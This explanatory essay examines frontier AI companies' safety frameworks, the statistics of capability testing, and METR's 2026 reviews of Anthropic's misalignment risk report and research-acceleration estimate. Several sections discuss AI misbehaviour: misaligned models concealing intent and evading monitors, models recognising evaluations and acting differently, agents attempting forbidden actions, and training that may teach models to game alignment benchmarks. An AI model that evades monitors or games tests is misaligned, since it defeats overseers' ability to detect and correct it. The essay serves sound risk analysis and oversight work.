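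OpenAI's "High" level and Google DeepMind's automation level describe what a model can do, so testers can look for it with hard tasks or an uplift trial. Anthropic's threshold and Google DeepMind's acceleration level describe how fast a whole company is progressing. The evidence for that consists of company records covering many months, so nobody can measure it by testing one model for ten days.

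Anthropic's threshold includes a number, which is an advantage because a company could argue for a long time about whether progress is "substantially" faster. According to FutureSearch, Google's model card for Gemini 4 Argon lists both of Google DeepMind's levels as not reached.

### How the frameworks scored

The SaferAI study graded twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest at 34%, Cohere scored lowest at 8%, and the median was 18%. A company that matched its best competitor on every criterion would score 54%. The totals are low partly because those older industries have had decades to learn from accidents.

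Every company scored below 25% on stating how much risk it would accept. Most used phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Several measured their risk relative to competitors, which would let them all relax their standards together. The reviewers also found that some companies had weakened their commitments over time without a clear justification.

The study graded documents, so a company may behave better or worse than its score suggests. It also gave credit for making a commitment without judging how good the commitment was. But the wording matters legally, because under California's SB 53 a company can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework. It is unclear what counts as a violation, but a company that promises little has a lower risk of being fined.

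### The argument that a model cannot do it

To show that a model is safe to use, a company needs both test results and a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the risk is acceptable. The SaferAI study describes three common types of argument: that the model lacks the dangerous capability (inability), that safeguards would prevent harm even if the model had that capability (control), and that the model is unlikely to attempt harm (alignment).

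Inability arguments are attractive because they don't depend on the model's intentions or on safeguards that someone might get around. But they require evidence that a model can't do something, and a few failed attempts are weak evidence.

Suppose an agent fails a dangerous task in all six runs, the number METR normally uses. If its true success rate is p, and the runs are independent, the chance of six failures is (1 − p)⁶. This chance is 5% when

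p = 1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

At 95% confidence, six failures in six attempts rule out only success rates above 39%. An attacker with a 39% chance per attempt would succeed at least once in five attempts about 92% of the time. Testers would need 59 failures in a row to lower this upper limit to 5%, and 299 to lower it to 1%.

Adding more tasks helps less than it seems. If a model fails six runs on each of 20 tasks, the 120 failures put an upper limit of about 2.5% on its average success rate. But a model with a 40% chance on one task and no chance on the other 19 would average only 2%. If success on that one task is enough to cause the harm, the low average does not rule the harm out. The limit also applies only to the scaffold, tools and budget that the testers used.

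### When models pass the tests

Until late 2025, tests could still support an inability argument about AI research. METR estimated the time horizon of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 75 to 350 minutes, far below METR's cautious limit of 20 hours. After its GPT-5 evaluation, which also drew on the model's written reasoning and OpenAI's assurances, METR warned that extending this approach would take considerable work as models rapidly became more capable.

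The argument weakens once models start to pass, because successes do not set a useful upper limit on the true success rate. A model that succeeds in four runs out of six could have a true rate as high as 94%. The evaluator then has to argue that the real task is much harder than the test, and the test does not measure how much harder. This happened with Mythos 5 in June 2026, although METR still saw the model occasionally misread nuanced instructions in difficult tasks.

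Anthropic has the same problem with its own tests. SiliconANGLE reports that in August the company said it had not reached its threshold for AI research but was "less confident in this assessment" than before, because its best internal benchmarks had saturated.

Evaluators can also look at what a model has done since its release. In May, METR agreed that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, partly because nobody had publicly reported the model automating any key field. This is reasonable evidence about a model that many people have used for months, but it isn't available when a developer decides whether to release the model. METR also criticised Anthropic's case for overlooking the harm a model could do by substantially speeding up AI research without fully automating it.

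### Safeguards, monitoring and behaviour

Companies that can't rely on inability need control and alignment arguments. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) uses all three kinds of argument to support its conclusion that the risk from misalignment, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend, is low. The report claims that Anthropic's models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, the ability to do harm without anyone noticing. It also claims that known misalignment would cause little harm and that severe, pervasive misalignment is very unlikely to have gone undetected. Anthropic supports the last claim with its experience of earlier models, its training methods and tests of the models' behaviour.

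The report also argues that safeguards would probably stop much of the harm if a model were misaligned. These include monitors that review the model's actions afterwards, filters that block actions as they happen, isolated test environments and human review of code changes. Anthropic is less confident about the worst case, in which misalignment is pervasive and unknown, and considers the harm from it only "somewhat likely" to be mitigated.

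If a model has a 2% chance of being badly misaligned, and the safeguards would miss a catastrophic attempt 30% of the time, the combined risk is at most 0.6%, provided the two numbers are independent. They may not be, because a misaligned model that was good at concealment could pass the behavioural tests and also evade the monitors. If it evaded them 90% of the time, the limit would be 1.8%. The control and alignment arguments therefore still depend partly on the inability argument that the model is bad at concealment.

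Behavioural evidence is also becoming harder to interpret, because models often recognise tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a forum post by a pseudonymous writer, examines Anthropic's results for Mythos 5.2. Anthropic had an investigator look for signs of test awareness inside the model as well as in its words, and a judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10. In 43% of the transcripts, the score indicated that the model had treated the situation as a test and that this had affected a real choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1.

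These percentages don't show that the models behaved better because they knew about the test, since a model might make a different choice without making a safer one. As cheema complains, Anthropic gave little or no estimate of the size or direction of the effect, which readers would need to correct the results. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues more broadly that nobody has a settled method for measuring whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control, and that it is hard to tell whether training has simply taught models to do well on alignment benchmarks.

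Anthropic's own disclosures weaken some of its evidence. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* covers training that exposed models' written reasoning to grading, and a case in which unmonitored, unrestricted agents had access to sensitive resources. Such grading makes transcripts less reliable, and monitoring can't catch what unmonitored agents do.

### Results with and without safeguards

Safeguards are part of the case for releasing most frontier models, so a developer should report dangerous-capability results both with and without them. In this invented example, two models have the same score in their released form:

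| | Score without safeguards | Score with safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 3% |
| Model B | 4% | 3% |

If someone found a way past the safeguards, Model A would become very dangerous, while Model B would hardly change. A reader who saw only the second column would miss this and think the models equally dangerous. The company needs the first column to decide how good its safeguards must be and how carefully to protect the weights, since a thief could remove refusals by retraining the model. Reporting only the first column would also mislead readers, because it would suggest that any customer could use Model A's full abilities.

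The score with safeguards is useful only if testers tried hard to get past them. If they asked each dangerous question once, with no attempt to get around a refusal, a score of 3% would be weak evidence of what a determined attacker could get from the model.

Two products can have the same underlying capabilities but pose different risks. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) explains that Fable and Mythos are the same underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards and is available to everyone, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos. A test result for Fable therefore doesn't show what an approved customer, or a thief with that customer's access, could do with Mythos.

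The same reasoning applies to a model's own misbehaviour. An evaluator can report how often an agent attempts a forbidden action and how often the attempt gets past the monitors. If a company reports only the successful attempts, a model that rarely misbehaves can look the same as one that often tries but is usually caught.

### METR's review of misalignment risk

In October, METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's August report. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was fairly lightweight because it relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have blocked or redacted the review but made no redactions.

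Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low" because of recent cybersecurity incidents. METR's best guess was that "low" was right, but it based this mainly on the limits of the models' capabilities and gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. METR did not think the evidence in Anthropic's report was enough to confidently rule out misalignment, and it was not confident that its own methods would detect a higher risk. After seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version, METR also thought the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

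METR and Anthropic therefore agreed on the level of risk but not on how well the evidence supported it. If the risk is low mainly because models are not yet capable enough, it will rise as they improve, unless safeguards and alignment methods improve too. METR's tests were also becoming less able to detect when models became capable enough. Their agreement that the risk from mid-2026 models was low is weak evidence about the risk from 2027 models.

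### Has Anthropic doubled its pace?

Anthropic gave METR much deeper access for its assessment of AI research. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the work ran from 12 August to 29 October and occupied the equivalent of roughly 2.5 full-time METR employees. The team interviewed about 15 people at Anthropic and studied data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and the use of AI.

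METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' abilities on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a speed-up near 1.3-fold or 3-fold. The main public evidence is AECI, Anthropic's version of an Epoch AI index that combines many benchmarks into one score. METR's central estimate is that this score rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95% interval from 1.5 to 2.8.

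The result depends considerably on the method of analysis. Other reasonable choices gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gave 1.4. METR suggested that the 1.4 figure may be lower because Anthropic's earlier results were too low, which would exaggerate its speed-up, or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' models. The conclusion also depends on whether unreleased models are counted. Mowshowitz points out that public models alone could be read as showing steady progress apart from one jump at Mythos.

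AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier, but did not mention that METR's estimate concerned well-specified tasks, where models improve fastest.

The cause of the speed-up matters as well as its size. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute, the computing power used to train models, did not explain the speed-up. METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI, though other factors probably played a larger role in late 2025. If progress is 1.9 times as fast and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, AI alone would make progress about 1.7 times as fast. Whether this meets Anthropic's threshold depends partly on whether the doubling must come entirely from AI.

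The speed-up estimate also depends on the baseline. Anthropic's policy compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate before AI contributed much to the research. If AI was already helping noticeably in 2025, progress during METR's comparison period was too fast to serve as that baseline, and METR's estimate is too low. If Anthropic had an earlier period of faster progress, the estimate is too high for the policy's comparison.

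Three judgements of the threshold differ mainly in confidence:

- In August, Anthropic said that it had not reached the threshold. Before selling shares to the public, it told investors in November that it "may imminently meet" it.
- METR thought it plausible that Anthropic's models of 15 July had already crossed it, but agreed that the risk of catastrophe from those models was low.
- Cotra, who works at METR but took no part in the assessment and did not see the unredacted version, concluded from the public report that Anthropic had crossed it.

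METR's two conclusions about the July models are compatible because the threshold is an early warning. A company should cross it before its models can cause a catastrophe, so that it has time to strengthen its safeguards, but how much time is uncertain. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop research from accelerating further over the next year, though Anthropic redacted its analysis of possible bottlenecks.

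### How much AI must be helping researchers

Cotra argues that AI must speed up researchers far more than twofold to double the overall pace of progress. Progress comes from better algorithms and more training compute. Suppose each used to contribute one unit a year. If training compute still contributes one, doubling the total to four requires three units from algorithms, so algorithmic progress must be three times as fast. With different assumptions, Cotra puts the figure at two to three times.

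Researchers also need computing power for experiments, and AI does not directly supply more of it. Cotra assumes that experiments and researchers' work matter equally, so that progress in algorithms is proportional to the square root of their product. Tripling progress without extra computing power would then require nine times as much work. Her range for this multiple at the start of the speed-up is four to nine, but she thinks it may now be about ten because the remaining good ideas are harder to find.

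This estimate depends heavily on the assumption about experiments. Tripling progress would take about five times as much work if researchers' work had twice the weight of computing power, but 27 times as much if it had half the weight. Cotra notes that Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, but METR's May review warned that earlier research had found it difficult to get accurate answers to such surveys. The general argument that AI can greatly change a laboratory's work well before it can run the laboratory is still convincing.

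### Claude Mythos 5.2 and the limits of testing before release

METR thought Mythos 5.2 probably could not fully automate AI research. But a model can fall well short of full automation and still help a company double its pace, so this judgement doesn't settle whether Anthropic has crossed its threshold. METR also saw the model as a substantial advance on verifiable tasks, which is consistent with continued acceleration. METR based this view on its own engineering test, a questionnaire and an interview with one of Anthropic's researchers.

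The timing also limits how useful such a summary can be. METR made its observations on 23 September, but they became public on 9 November, when Anthropic released the model. By then METR had completed its wider assessment, which covers an early version of the model under the name "Model 3 Early".

In its April 2025 evaluation of OpenAI's o3, METR wrote that capability testing before release was not enough by itself to manage the risk. METR (2025) later described plans to extend its risk assessments across the industry and periodically examine whole companies as well as individual models. Developers have also begun to act before a release is due. In September, Cotra wrote that both OpenAI and Anthropic had reported slowing some of their reinforcement learning to improve safety.

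Some models never reach a release decision. In August, Anthropic said it had no plans to release Model 2, which appeared to be more powerful than its best public model. A company can still use such a model in its own research, where the model could speed up development of the next generation or undermine the research. Anthropic's risk report covered Model 2, but a policy that required tests only before public release would not have.
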